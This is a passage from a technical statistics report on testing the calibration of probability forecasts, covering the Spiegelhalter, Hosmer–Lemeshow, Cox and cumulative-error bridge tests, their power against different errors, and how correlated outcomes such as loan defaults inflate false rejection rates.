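Two other proposals deal with that question more directly. Nattino, Pennell and Lemeshow (2020) compare H with a noncentral chi-square distribution, which describes the sum of squares when the z values have nonzero means. The null hypothesis then allows a certain amount of misfit, as if testing whether a true probability exceeds 10.5 percent instead of 10 percent. Lai and Liu (2018) leave the statistic unchanged and apply it to random subsamples of a standard size. Subsampling discards information the tester already has and, unlike the noncentral test, does not make the acceptable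 amount of error explicit.

Neither method helps if the outcomes are correlated, because correlation also makes H grow with the size of the groups.

### Testing without groups

Instead of grouping cases, one can add up (Yᵢ − pᵢ)²/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) over all of them. If the forecasts are correct, the expected total is the number of cases, n. In Koziol's data the total was 9,105 instead of 6,520, which is 6.4 standard deviations too high. The statistic gives a lot of weight to unlikely outcomes. A case with a forecast of 1 percent adds 99 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. A case with a forecast of 50 percent adds exactly 1 either way, so the statistic cannot detect errors in those forecasts.

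In *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2024) use cumulative errors instead, building on work by Tygert and by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues. They sort the cases from the lowest forecast to the highest and keep a running total of the errors Yᵢ − pᵢ. The total tends to rise where the forecasts are too low and fall where they are too high. Calculating it doesn't require the groups or smoothing needed to estimate the event frequency near a particular forecast.

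To judge the total, they plot it as a path. With T = Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the position of the path after i cases and the time at which it gets there are

Sᵢ = (1/√T) Σ (Yⱼ − pⱼ) and tᵢ = (1/T) Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ),

where both sums run over the first i cases. Time goes from 0 to 1, and each case takes up time in proportion to its variance. If the forecasts are right and the outcomes independent, the path behaves in large samples like Brownian motion, a random path that averages zero and has a variance equal to the elapsed time.

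A simple test rejects at the 5 percent level if the path's greatest distance from zero exceeds 2.24. Sadatsafavi and Petkau's own proposal, the bridge test, has two parts. The first uses the end point Sₙ, which is the z value of the pooled binomial test, to check whether the forecasts are right on average. The second subtracts the straight line joining the path's start and end, which leaves a curve that begins and ends at zero, called a Brownian bridge. It uses this curve's greatest distance from zero, with a 5 percent cut-off of 1.36, to check whether the errors vary with the forecast. The two parts are independent in large samples, so Fisher's method can combine their p-values by comparing −2(ln p_A + ln p_B) with a chi-square distribution on four degrees of freedom.

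In the invented table, the path is at 0.93 after the 10 percent group, 2.16 after the 30 percent group and 2.62 at the end. Subtracting the straight line leaves only 0.36 and 0.29 at the first two points, so almost all of the misfit is in the overall level. The example is only an illustration, because the method assumes that no two forecasts are equal. Within a group of equal forecasts, the path depends on the order of the cases, and the same problem arises in the beetle data.

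Sadatsafavi and Petkau simulated correct forecasts 10,000 times for each of several sample sizes and event rates. Both tests rejected between 4.5 and 5.5 percent of these forecasts in samples of 250 or more, and too few in smaller samples. They suggest a T of at least 30, which corresponds to about 40 events when the average forecast is 15.5 percent and 72 when it is 50 percent. For smaller samples, a tester can simulate the outcomes as described above.

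They then compared the power of the tests on forecasts that were wrong in known ways, with samples of 100, 250 and 1,000 cases. In the first set of simulations, a likelihood-ratio test of a straight calibration line did best, because the errors had exactly the form it is designed to detect. The bridge test came second in almost all settings, ahead of the Hosmer–Lemeshow test with ten groups. The main exception was when only the overall level was wrong, which leaves no error for the bridge part of the test to detect.

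In a study of heart attack patients, the bridge part of the test detected miscalibration that the end point missed. Sadatsafavi and Petkau fitted a model of death within 30 days to 500 patients and tested it on 23,034 others. The average forecast was about right, with a p-value of 0.49 for the end point, but the bridge reached a distance of 3.34, and the combined p-value was below 0.001. The model overstated the risk by 8.6 percentage points on average for patients with forecasts above 23 percent, and understated it by 0.4 points for the rest. A model fitted to all 17,796 available patients passed the test, with a combined p-value of 0.27.

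For a logistic regression tested on the data used to fit it, the end point is always zero, so only the bridge part is needed. A later paper, *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* (2025), extends the method to forecasts of how much a treatment will help a particular patient.

A test based on cumulative errors avoids the choice of groups but still assumes that outcomes are independent. Its time scale uses the variances of the individual outcomes and ignores their covariances. If a common factor raises many risks at once, the cumulative error can drift far from zero even though the forecasts are correct.

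## The Spiegelhalter test based on the Brier score

The Spiegelhalter test uses each case's own forecast rather than grouping cases. It compares the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking weather forecasts, with the score expected if the forecast probabilities are correct. Spiegelhalter (1986) introduced the test to medical statistics in *Probabilistic prediction in patient management and clinical trials*.

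### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between outcome and forecast:

B = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − pᵢ)².

The Brier score lies between 0 and 1, and lower is better. A 10 percent forecast adds 0.81 to the sum if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. In the invented table, the 10 percent group adds 52 × 0.81 + 348 × 0.01 = 45.6. The other two groups add 90.4 and 46.8, so the total is 182.8 and the score is 0.1828. Forecasting 50 percent for every case would score 0.25 whatever happened, and forecasting the overall frequency of 31.4 percent would score 0.215 on this table.

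If the true probability of an event is q, the expected score of a forecast p is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero when p = q, so forecasters get the best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. The mean absolute difference between outcome and forecast is not strictly proper, because for an event with a probability of 10 percent, a forecast of zero minimises its expected value.

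The first term, q(1 − q), depends only on the event and is usually much larger than the second. Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, points out that a forecast that is off by ten percentage points adds only 0.01 to the expected score. If the true probability rises from 10 to 20 percent, the expected score rises by 0.07, even if the forecast equals the true probability in both cases.

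### From the score to a test

If every forecast is right, the expected score is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.168 for the invented cases. The actual score is 0.0148 higher. Because Y is either 0 or 1, Y² equals Y, and expanding the square for a single case gives

(Y − p)² − p(1 − p) = (Y − p)(1 − 2p).

The gap between the actual and the expected score is therefore the mean of (Yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ). Nothing so far requires the outcomes to be independent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values even when the terms are correlated.

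Independence enters with the variance. The variance of Σ(Yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ)² + 2 Σ (1 − 2pᵢ)(1 − 2pⱼ) cov(Yᵢ, Yⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs of cases. The test drops this second sum, which is zero if the outcomes are independent. Dividing by the standard deviation that remains gives

z = Σ(Yᵢ − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1 − 2pᵢ)²).

With many independent cases and correct forecasts, z approximately follows a standard normal distribution. For the invented table:

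| Forecast | Excess events | Weight (1 − 2p) | Weighted excess | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 23.04 |
| 30% | 16 | 0.4 | 6.4 | 13.44 |
| 60% | 6 | −0.2 | −1.2 | 1.92 |
| All | 34 | | 14.8 | 38.40 |

So z = 14.8/√38.4 = 2.39, and the two-sided p-value is 1.7 percent.

The normal approximation is less reliable in small samples. Koziol simulated samples of 10 to 80 cases and found that the approximation sets the upper cut-offs too low, so the test rejects correct forecasts too often. Simulating the outcomes, as for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, avoids this problem.

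The formula also assumes that the outcomes were not used to produce the forecasts. In the simulations of *Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, the test rejected almost no correct models when applied to the data used to fit them, and it also missed real misfit. The errors of a fitted logistic regression sum to zero, and so do their products with each explanatory variable, which makes the numerator of z small but leaves the denominator unchanged.

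### What the weights do

The weight 1 − 2p falls from 1 for a forecast of 0 percent to 0 at 50 percent and −1 at 100 percent. Forecasts between 45 and 55 percent have weights of at most 0.1 in size, so they have little effect on z. A forecast of 50 percent has no weight because it adds 0.25 to the Brier score whether or not the event happens. If every forecast is 50 percent, the numerator and denominator of z are both zero, so z is undefined and the test cannot reject the forecasts even if the event never happens.

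The sign flips for forecasts above 50 percent. A 60 percent forecast adds 0.16 to the score if the event occurs and 0.36 if it does not, so extra events improve the score. The six extra events in the 60 percent group therefore lower the numerator by 1.2, even though the forecasts in that group are too low, as they are in the other two groups.

A positive z means that the outcomes were harder to predict than the forecasts implied, with too many events among the low forecasts, too few among the high ones, or both. A negative z means that they were easier to predict. Koziol simulated 1,000 forecasts that were all five percentage points too low. z averages about 4.5 if the forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 45 percent, and about −3.8 if they are spread evenly between 50 and 95 percent. A tester who wants to detect errors in either direction should therefore use a two-sided test, although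 errors on the two sides of 50 percent can still cancel out.

The weights matter much less for loans. A PD of 0.5 percent has a weight of 0.99 and a PD of 3.5 percent has a weight of 0.93, so the result is close to the pooled binomial test's. If all the PDs are equal, the weight cancels and the two z values are identical. A positive z then means too many defaults, so a bank supervisor can use a one-sided test.

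Koziol shows that the mean absolute difference between forecasts and outcomes deviates from its expected value by the same amount as the Brier score does, so it gives the same weights and the same z. The test therefore does not depend on the Brier score being a proper scoring rule.

### Three results for the same data

The tests disagree about the invented forecasts. The p-values here are two-sided for both z tests:

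| Test | Statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled binomial | z = 2.62 | 0.9% |
| Spiegelhalter | z = 2.39 | 1.7% |
| Hosmer–Lemeshow | H = 7.80 | 5.0% |

All three groups have more events than forecast, which suits the pooled test because it adds up the excesses. The Spiegelhalter test also keeps the direction of the errors, but it gives the excess in the 30 percent group half the weight of that in the 10 percent group. It gives the excess in the 60 percent group a small negative weight, which offsets part of the other two. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test ignores the direction and falls just short of significance at the 5 percent level.

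In Koziol's data on 6,520 people with forecasts of heart disease and stroke, by contrast, the Spiegelhalter z is 4.78 and the pooled z is only about 2.4. The squared differences added up to 718.24, against an expected 642.19, and the Brier score was 0.110. The weighted excess of 76 is larger than the unweighted excess of 61 even though no weight is above 1, which can only happen if some of the higher forecasts were too high while lower ones were too low. These errors offset each other in the pooled test, but the Spiegelhalter test gives more weight to the low forecasts.

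### Why a good score is not a passed test

The Brier score is a poor guide to calibration because it depends so much on the events being forecast. Hoessly simulated forecasts of osteoporosis and smoking, taking the true probabilities from two models fitted to the same health survey. Osteoporosis forecasts that were ten percentage points too high had a better median score (0.064) than perfect smoking forecasts (0.168). Only 7 percent of the people surveyed had osteoporosis, so even poor forecasts scored well.

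The three-part split described at the start of this report divides the Brier score of 0.183 in the invented table into 0.215 for the uncertainty of the events, minus 0.034 for discrimination, plus 0.001 for miscalibration. Miscalibration is less than 1 percent of the score. The Spiegelhalter test can still detect it because it compares the score with the one expected if the forecast probabilities were correct, not with zero or with other forecasters' scores.

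The 0.0148 gap between the two does not measure the miscalibration, however. If the true probability in the 10 percent group is 13 percent, the expected score there is 0.114 instead of 0.09. A correct forecast of 13 percent would still have an expected score of 0.113, so most of this increase comes from the events being more uncertain than the forecasts implied.

A forecaster can therefore fail the test by scoring too well. Suppose only 28 events had happened in the 10 percent group and 104 in the 30 percent group, with 126 in the 60 percent group as before. The Brier score would improve from 0.183 to 0.151, but z would be −2.78, a clearer rejection than in the original table. Conversely, a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency for every case can pass.

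*Weighted Brier Score* (2024), a paper on medical risk models, notes that some researchers still equate the Brier score with calibration. It also proposes a weighted version of the Spiegelhalter test, because the ordinary version assesses calibration only across all forecasts together.

### The test in medicine and machine learning

Medical researchers often report the test because it is part of a widely used validation routine in the statistical software R. Pavia-Velandia, Torres-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of predictive scores for in-hospital mortality in surgical infective endocarditis*, checked three risk scores on 70 patients in Bogotá who had surgery for a heart infection. Of these patients, 21 (30 percent) died, but the median forecast of two of the scores was only 7 to 8 percent. The test rejected the calibration of all three scores, with p-values below 0.001. The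 score with the best Brier score, 0.212, also underestimated the risk most, according to a separate measure of average error. None of the three did better than a forecast of 30 percent for every patient, which would have had a Brier score of 0.21, though the death rate was not known in advance.

Yang, Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Interpretable machine learning model for early prediction of deep vein thrombosis*, tested forecasts of blood clots in intensive care patients aged 75 or over. They report Spiegelhalter p-values of 0.856 for 515 patients at the hospital where they developed the model and 0.864 for 533 patients at another hospital. For the first group, they also fitted a calibration line. Its intercept, which should be zero, was −0.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.35 to −0.05, which suggests a small error that the test did not detect. Yang and colleagues describe lower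 Brier scores as a sign of better calibration, the misreading that Hoessly warns against. At the second hospital, the model's Brier score was 0.158, only slightly better than the 0.166 for forecasting the actual clot rate of 21 percent for everyone.

In machine learning, *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) used the size of z to rank 21 prediction methods on 30 tasks, each split into five test sets, for 150 test sets in all. If a method's forecasts were calibrated, z would fall outside ±1.96 in about 5 percent of the test sets. It did so in 40 percent for CatBoost, 81 percent for LightGBM and 97 percent for XGBoost, three popular programs that combine many decision trees.

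The method with the best average rank for z gave every case the same forecast, the overall event frequency, and it ranked worst for discrimination. It did well on z partly because Manokhin had split the data so that each test set contained nearly the same share of events as the training data.

Manokhin then adjusted the programs' forecasts with Venn–Abers, a recalibration method. For XGBoost, the average size of z fell from 8.70 to 1.26 and the Brier score improved by 5 percent. CatBoost's forecasts also looked better calibrated, with the average size of z falling by about a third, but their Brier score became 2 percent worse.

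### The objection to testing for perfect forecasts

Besides objecting to the independence assumption, Lai, Gross and Shen (2011) argue in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts* that the null hypothesis is unrealistic. No forecaster knows the true probability of every event, so with enough cases the test should be expected to reject, and a rejection then conveys little about how good the forecasts are. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* also treats rejection as inevitable in a large enough sample. As with the binomial test, errors of a fraction of a percentage point are enough to cause rejection in such a sample.

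Part of the objection, though, depends on how one reads the null hypothesis. Lai and colleagues take it to mean that each forecast equals the actual probability of its event. The derivation requires only that the forecasts are calibrated and that the outcomes are independent given the forecasts. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, a paper on logistic regression when data are sparse, states the null hypothesis in this weaker form. A doctor's forecasts can satisfy this version even if the doctor lacks a patient's test results and so does not know the patient's actual risk.

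Lai and colleagues point to another reformulation, by Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid in 1993. Its null hypothesis is that the events come from the forecaster's probability model, so it no longer refers to unknown true probabilities. This makes the claim clearer, but a slightly wrong model will still fail in a large enough sample. According to *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026), even the weaker condition of exact calibration is unattainable, so the paper measures the amount of miscalibration instead.

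The test is still worth running, especially when data are limited. With 70 patients, only a large error is likely to produce a p-value below 0.001, so the rejection of the three surgical risk scores is informative. In a small sample, the test also helps prevent overinterpreting a gap that chance could explain. In a very large sample, a pass is informative because it rules out all but small errors of the kind the test can detect, while a rejection is mainly a reason to measure how large the errors are.

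For that purpose, Lai and colleagues propose estimating the average error and giving a confidence interval. If cases fall into groups that share the same true probability, the variation of outcomes within each group gives an estimate of the unavoidable part of the Brier score. Subtracting this part from the score leaves an estimate of the mean squared difference between the forecasts and the true probabilities. In the invented table, the unavoidable part is about 0.1822, which leaves 0.0006. Its square root is about 2.5 percentage points, which a forecaster can compare with the accuracy a decision requires.

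## Which kinds of miscalibration each test detects

The three tests gave p-values of 0.9, 1.7 and 5.0 percent for the same 1,000 invented cases because each combines the errors differently. If the outcomes are independent, how a test combines the errors determines which kinds of miscalibration it can detect.

### The weighted residual sum

Statisticians call the difference between an outcome and its forecast, Yᵢ − pᵢ, a residual. Suppose a tester multiplies each residual by a weight wᵢ, adds up the results and divides by the standard deviation that independence implies:

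z = Σ wᵢ(Yᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Setting every weight to 1 gives the pooled binomial test, and setting wᵢ = 1 − 2pᵢ gives the Spiegelhalter test. If the true probabilities are qᵢ, the expected value of z is

Σ wᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ) / √(Σ wᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

A test of this form therefore has little power when the weighted errors add up to about zero, however large the individual errors are.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test calculates one such sum for each group, with a weight of 1 inside the group and 0 outside it, and adds the squares of the resulting z values. Ebrahim (2026), in *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression*, treats the group z values as the coordinates of a point. H is the point's squared distance from the origin, while a single weighted residual sum measures the distance in one direction only. H is therefore the largest z² that any choice of group weights could produce. In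 the invented table, weights of 0.33, 0.19 and 0.125 (each group's excess divided by its variance) give z = 2.79, so z² = 7.80. A tester who picked those weights after seeing the outcomes and used the normal distribution would report a p-value of 0.5 percent. The chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom accounts for this choice and gives 5.0 percent.

If the tester knows the pattern of errors in advance, the best weight for each case is the error divided by the variance, (qᵢ − pᵢ)/(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)), where pᵢ is the forecast and qᵢ is the true probability. The pooled test therefore works best when the forecasts are all too low, or all too high, by an amount proportional to p(1 − p). The Spiegelhalter test works best when the forecasts are too extreme, with the largest errors at forecasts near 21 and 79 percent and no error at 50 percent.

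### Overconfidence and a uniform shift

Suppose a forecaster gives 500 cases a probability of 20 percent and another 500 a probability of 80 percent. If the true rates are 25 and 75 percent, the forecasts are overconfident, meaning too close to 0 or 100 percent. On average, the first group will have 25 more events than forecast and the second 25 fewer. If the true rates are 25 and 85 percent, all the forecasts are five percentage points too low, and each group will average 25 more events than forecast.

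Under the null hypothesis, the variance is 500 × 0.16 = 80 in each group and 160 in total, so the total count has a standard deviation of 12.65. With overconfidence, the two groups' errors cancel in the pooled test, so its expected z is 0. The Spiegelhalter test weights the groups by 0.6 and −0.6, so their weighted errors add up to 15 + 15 = 30. The weighted sum has a standard deviation of 0.6 × 12.65 = 7.59, which gives an expected z of 3.95. With the uniform shift, the expected z is 50/12.65 = 3.95 for the pooled test and 0 for the Spiegelhalter test.

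The Hosmer–Lemeshow test squares the errors, so it responds equally to both cases. Its noncentrality, the sum of the squared expected group z values, is 25²/80 + 25²/80 = 15.6 on two degrees of freedom. In this example, its statistic H is the sum of the squared z values from the pooled and Spiegelhalter tests, because with two equal groups those tests measure the errors along perpendicular directions.

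The normal approximation turns these figures into power at the 5 percent level, with two-sided z tests:

| True rates | Pooled binomial | Spiegelhalter | Hosmer–Lemeshow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 80% (correct) | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 25% and 75% (overconfident) | 7% | 97% | 94% |
| 25% and 85% (all too low) | 98% | 5% | 95% |
| 25% and 80% (one group wrong) | 51% | 51% | 69% |

The pooled test rejects the overconfident forecasts slightly more than 5 percent of the time only because outcomes with true rates of 25 and 75 percent vary more than the forecasts imply. A common factor such as a recession pushes both groups in the same direction, as the uniform shift does, so it would affect the pooled test far more than the Spiegelhalter test.

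When the forecasts are wrong in only one group, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test detects the error more often than either z test, because each z test puts half of its weight on cases that contain no error. It does worse than a z test when the error is exactly the kind that z test is designed to detect. If all the forecasts are three points too low, for instance, the pooled test detects the error about two thirds of the time and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test about 55 percent of the time.

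Power against the uniform shift falls as the number of groups increases. If the tester splits each half of the 1,000 cases at random into five groups, the noncentrality remains 15.6 but the degrees of freedom increase from two to ten, and the power falls from 95 to about 78 percent.

### Overconfidence among rare events

The example favors the Spiegelhalter test because the forecasts lie on both sides of 50 percent, which gives the weights opposite signs. If all the forecasts are on one side, the weights have the same sign and the test can miss overconfidence too.

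Suppose a bank gives 5,000 borrowers a PD of 0.5 percent and another 5,000 a PD of 3.5 percent, and the true PDs are 1 and 3 percent. The bank exaggerates the difference between its safe and risky borrowers. On average, the safe grade has 25 more defaults than forecast and the risky grade has 25 fewer, so the pooled test again has an expected z of 0. The Spiegelhalter weights are almost equal at such low PDs, so the errors nearly cancel and the expected z is only 0.1. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test has a noncentrality of 28.8 and would almost always reject.

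### Cox's intercept and slope

In 1958 the statistician David Cox proposed a test that looks for both a uniform shift and overconfidence. It uses the log-odds of a probability, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 for 50 percent, −1.39 for 20 percent and 1.39 for 80 percent. The tester fits a straight line,

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the forecast,

and tests whether the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1, as they are for calibrated forecasts. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. With a slope of 0.8, for example, events with a forecast of 90 percent happen about 85 percent of the time, and those with a forecast of 10 percent about 15 percent of the time. A slope above 1 means that the forecasts are too cautious. If the slope is 1, a positive intercept means that they are too low.

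The usual version is a likelihood-ratio test, which divides the probability of the observed outcomes under the best-fitting line by their probability under the original forecasts. If the forecasts are correct, twice the logarithm of this ratio approximately follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. For small errors, the test amounts to combining two sums of residuals, one unweighted and the other weighted by the log-odds.

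In the example with 500 forecasts of 20 percent and 500 of 80 percent, overconfidence has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 0.79, and the uniform shift has an intercept of 0.32 and a slope of 1.02. A straight line can pass through any two points, so here Cox's test has about the same power as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test with two groups. Cox's test has an advantage when the forecasts take many values, because it still uses only two degrees of freedom while the usual Hosmer–Lemeshow test uses ten. For the bank's borrowers the slope is 0.57, so Cox's test also detects the error that the Spiegelhalter test misses.

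The intercept-and-slope test fits a straight line, so it can miss miscalibration that follows a curve. Sadatsafavi and Petkau found in simulations that the test did well when the errors followed a straight line, but they also tried curved errors. In the most curved case, an event with a true probability of 73 percent could receive a forecast of 62 percent, while one with a true probability of 95 percent received 99 percent. The forecasts were too cautious in the middle and too extreme at the ends. The best straight line averages these two errors, so the test sometimes had low power.

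Ebrahim's paper on the grouped test shows the same problem in real data. Ebrahim fitted a model to 34,993 diabetes patients to predict readmission to hospital within 30 days, then tested it on 34,994 others. Cox's test gave a slope of 0.85 and a p-value of 0.001. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test with ten groups gave a p-value below 0.00001, because most of the misfit was curved. Patients with forecasts of 7 to 11 percent returned up to 1.5 percentage points more often than predicted, while the tenth with the highest forecasts returned 1.7 points less often. With 500, 1,000 or 2,000 groups, the p-values were 0.06, 0.15 and 0.055, so the same curved error no longer led to rejection.

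The GiViTI calibration belt, a test from an Italian intensive-care research group, accounts for curvature by adding squared and higher-power terms to Cox's line when they improve the fit enough. Otherwise, it gives the same p-value as Cox's test.

### Power in simulations

The most relevant simulations use forecasts made without the test data, as in the examples above. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) registered his analysis plan before running the main study. He simulated patients with known true risks, used eight methods, including logistic regressions and pretrained neural networks, to forecast those risks, and tested the forecasts on new patients. The study covered 58 scenarios, most with event rates of 3, 10 or 30 percent. The main test samples had 1,000 cases, or 3,334 when events were rarest.

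On correct forecasts, the pooled, Spiegelhalter and Cox tests all rejected about 5 percent of the time. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test also did so on average, but its rate varied more between scenarios. Ebrahim then compared how often the tests rejected forecasts with a given average gap from the true risk:

| Average gap | Cox | Hosmer–Lemeshow | Pooled binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | about 41% | 35% | not stated |
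| 5 percentage points | 98% | about 94% | 66% |

The Spiegelhalter test was also among the four weakest of the eleven tests, and the study's design probably explains much of this. Models fitted to small samples tend to be overconfident even when their average forecast is about right, so the pooled test detects little. With event rates of 30 percent or less, most forecasts are below 50 percent, where the Spiegelhalter test behaves much like the pooled test.

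Ebrahim's paper on the grouped test includes a smaller comparison with ten kinds of misfit. He adjusted every test's cut-off so that it rejected 5 percent of correct forecasts. The average power was 27 percent for Spiegelhalter, 34 percent for Hosmer–Lemeshow, 41 percent for Cox's test and 42 percent for his own test, EDGE. EDGE reduces the group z values to four shapes (a constant, a tilt and two kinds of bend), so it uses four degrees of freedom however many groups there are. Cox's test had up to 14 points more power than EDGE for simple shifts and thresholds, and EDGE had up to 21 points more for U-shaped errors and missing interactions.

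A weakness of Cox's test in the same study was its sensitivity to a few bad forecasts. Ebrahim reversed the sign of one input for ten patients in every thousand, which made their forecasts badly wrong but left the model correct for everyone else. Cox's test then rejected the model 16 percent of the time, while the Spiegelhalter and Hosmer–Lemeshow tests stayed below 10 percent. The likely reason is that Cox's test weights outcomes by the log-odds of the forecast, and Spiegelhalter's by 1 − 2p. Between forecasts of 10 percent and 0.1 percent, the log-odds triple in size but 1 − 2p grows by only a quarter, so a few contradictory outcomes at extreme forecasts count for much more in Cox's test.

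A test's average power depends on the mix of errors the researcher simulates. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* suggests that the Spiegelhalter test is less powerful than Hosmer–Lemeshow, because it gave weaker evidence of miscalibration when researchers distorted calibrated forecasts. With forecasts of 20 and 80 percent, which test is more powerful depends on whether the researcher makes the forecasts overconfident or shifts them all in one direction.

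*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers*, the largest recent comparison, applied about 25 tests to samples of 200 to 5,000 cases, with 10,000 simulated data sets for each scenario. It measured size on correct models with five distributions of the explanatory variables, and power on models that omitted a squared term or an interaction. The Hosmer–Lemeshow test had roughly the right size but less power than several newer tests. The Spiegelhalter test almost never rejected a model, and the intercept-and-slope test had no power, so the study advises against relying on either.

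That advice does not carry over to forecasts made in advance, because the benchmark ran each test on the data used to fit the model. A fitted logistic regression always has a calibration intercept of 0 and slope of 1 on its own data, so the intercept-and-slope statistic is zero whatever is wrong with the model. The benchmark's explanation for the lack of power is the curved shape of the simulated errors, but the test could not have detected a straight-line error on these data either. Reusing the fitting data also caused the Spiegelhalter test's low rejection rate. In Ebrahim's simulations with new patients, both tests rejected wrong forecasts.

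### What a pass rules out

Passing the pooled test mainly limits the average error. If z is exactly 0 for the 1,000 forecasts of 20 and 80 percent, a 95 percent confidence interval for the average error runs from −2.5 to +2.5 percentage points. But if every event has a probability of 50 percent, the forecasts are almost worthless, and the test still rejects only about 12 percent of the time because the 30-point errors in the two groups cancel.

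The Spiegelhalter test can miss equally large errors when they all go in the same direction. If the true rates for forecasts of 20 and 80 percent are 40 and 100 percent, every forecast is 20 points too low, but the expected z is still 0. These forecasts would pass the test about 98 percent of the time.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau describe a hierarchy from medical statistics, proposed by Van Calster and colleagues in 2016, that names some of these distinctions. Mean calibration requires only that the average forecast matches the average outcome, which the pooled test checks. Weak calibration requires an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, the null hypothesis of Cox's test. Moderate calibration requires events to happen as often as forecast at every forecast value, which is the definition of calibration used for all three tests here. Strong calibration also requires correct forecasts for every combination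 of the explanatory variables.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test is meant to assess moderate calibration, but it checks only group averages. The Spiegelhalter test does not correspond to any level of the calibration hierarchy. Its z statistic has an expected value of 0 for calibrated forecasts, but also for many miscalibrated ones.

A pass is also weak evidence of calibration if the test had too few cases to detect the error that matters. With 250 cases instead of 1,000, the pooled test detects the five-point shift only about half the time, and the Hosmer–Lemeshow test about 40 percent of the time. A tester can calculate this power before collecting outcomes, because it depends only on the forecasts and the size and pattern of the error.

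A tester concerned about both shifts and overconfidence can run both z tests, each at the 2.5 percent level, which keeps the probability of any false rejection at or below 5 percent. For the 1,000 forecasts of 20 and 80 percent, this detects either five-point error about 95 percent of the time, about as often as the Hosmer–Lemeshow test. The tester also learns which kind of error it was.

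## How correlated outcomes distort the rate of false rejections

The power figures in the previous section assume independent outcomes. When events tend to happen together, a test can reject correct forecasts far more often than its nominal level implies, because its formula leaves out part of the variance.

### The missing variance

Suppose n cases share the forecast p and the forecast is right. Each outcome has a variance of p(1 − p). If the correlation between any two outcomes is δ, each pair has a covariance of δp(1 − p). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the variance of a sum counts each covariance twice, so the variance of the event count is

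np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)δp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)δ].

The expression in square brackets is the variance inflation, the factor by which correlation multiplies the variance that the test assumes. Survey statisticians call it the design effect. With 1,000 cases, a correlation of 0.1 percent about doubles the variance, and a correlation of 1 percent multiplies it by about 11.

The z value still has the old standard deviation in its denominator, so it varies too much by a factor of √(1 + (n − 1)δ). A one-sided test that rejects when z exceeds a cut-off c therefore has a size of approximately

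1 − Φ(c/√(1 + (n − 1)δ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. For 1,000 cases and a nominal level of 5 percent (c = 1.645), the size is about 12 percent if δ is 0.1 percent and 31 percent if δ is 1 percent. The formula treats the count as normally distributed. Correlated counts are often strongly skewed, so it can be well off.

Outcomes are often correlated only within clusters. With clusters of m cases each, the variance inflation is 1 + (m − 1)δ, however many clusters there are. Blöchlinger's *Validation of Default Probabilities* compares loans with weather forecasts. A forecaster who covers two regions of a state every day for a year has 365 clusters of two cases. A cold front may bring rain to both regions, but the inflation cannot exceed 2. A bank that tests one year of forecasts may have thousands of borrowers in a single cluster, so its inflation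 can be much larger.

### The one-factor model

To work out δ for loans, researchers usually start from the one-factor model, which also underlies the Basel capital formulas. Each borrower i has a hidden variable Rᵢ, which represents the change in the value of the borrower's assets over the year:

Rᵢ = √ρ X + √(1 − ρ) εᵢ.

X is the common factor, the state of the economy, and εᵢ is the borrower's individual luck. X and the εᵢ are independent standard normal variables, so Rᵢ is standard normal too. The correlation between any two borrowers' hidden variables is ρ, the asset correlation. A borrower with a PD of p defaults if Rᵢ is at or below the threshold γ = Φ⁻¹(p), which is −2.33 for a PD of 1 percent.

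Now fix the state of the economy at X = x. The borrower defaults if εᵢ is at most (γ − √ρ x)/√(1 − ρ), so the conditional PD is

p(x) = Φ((γ − √ρ x)/√(1 − ρ)).

For a PD of 1 percent and an asset correlation of 5 percent, the conditional PDs are:

| State of the economy, x | +2 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional PD | 0.22% | 0.44% | 0.85% | 1.55% | 2.69% |

Since the εᵢ are independent, the borrowers default independently of one another once x is fixed. The probability that two of them both default is then p(x)². Averaging this over all values of x and subtracting p² gives the covariance of the two outcomes, which is therefore the variance of the conditional PD. Blöchlinger (2005), in *Testing Probability Calibrations*, derives this for common-factor models in general. In the one-factor model, the outcome correlation is

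δ = (Φ₂(γ, γ; ρ) − p²)/(p(1 − p)),

where Φ₂ is the probability that two standard normal variables with correlation ρ are both at or below γ.

An asset correlation of 5 percent gives an outcome correlation of 0.41 percent for a PD of 1 percent, and 1.20 percent for a PD of 5 percent. The outcome correlation is much smaller because two borrowers' assets can rise and fall together for years without either borrower defaulting. But in a grade of 1,000 borrowers, an outcome correlation of 0.41 percent still multiplies the variance of the number of defaults by 5.1.

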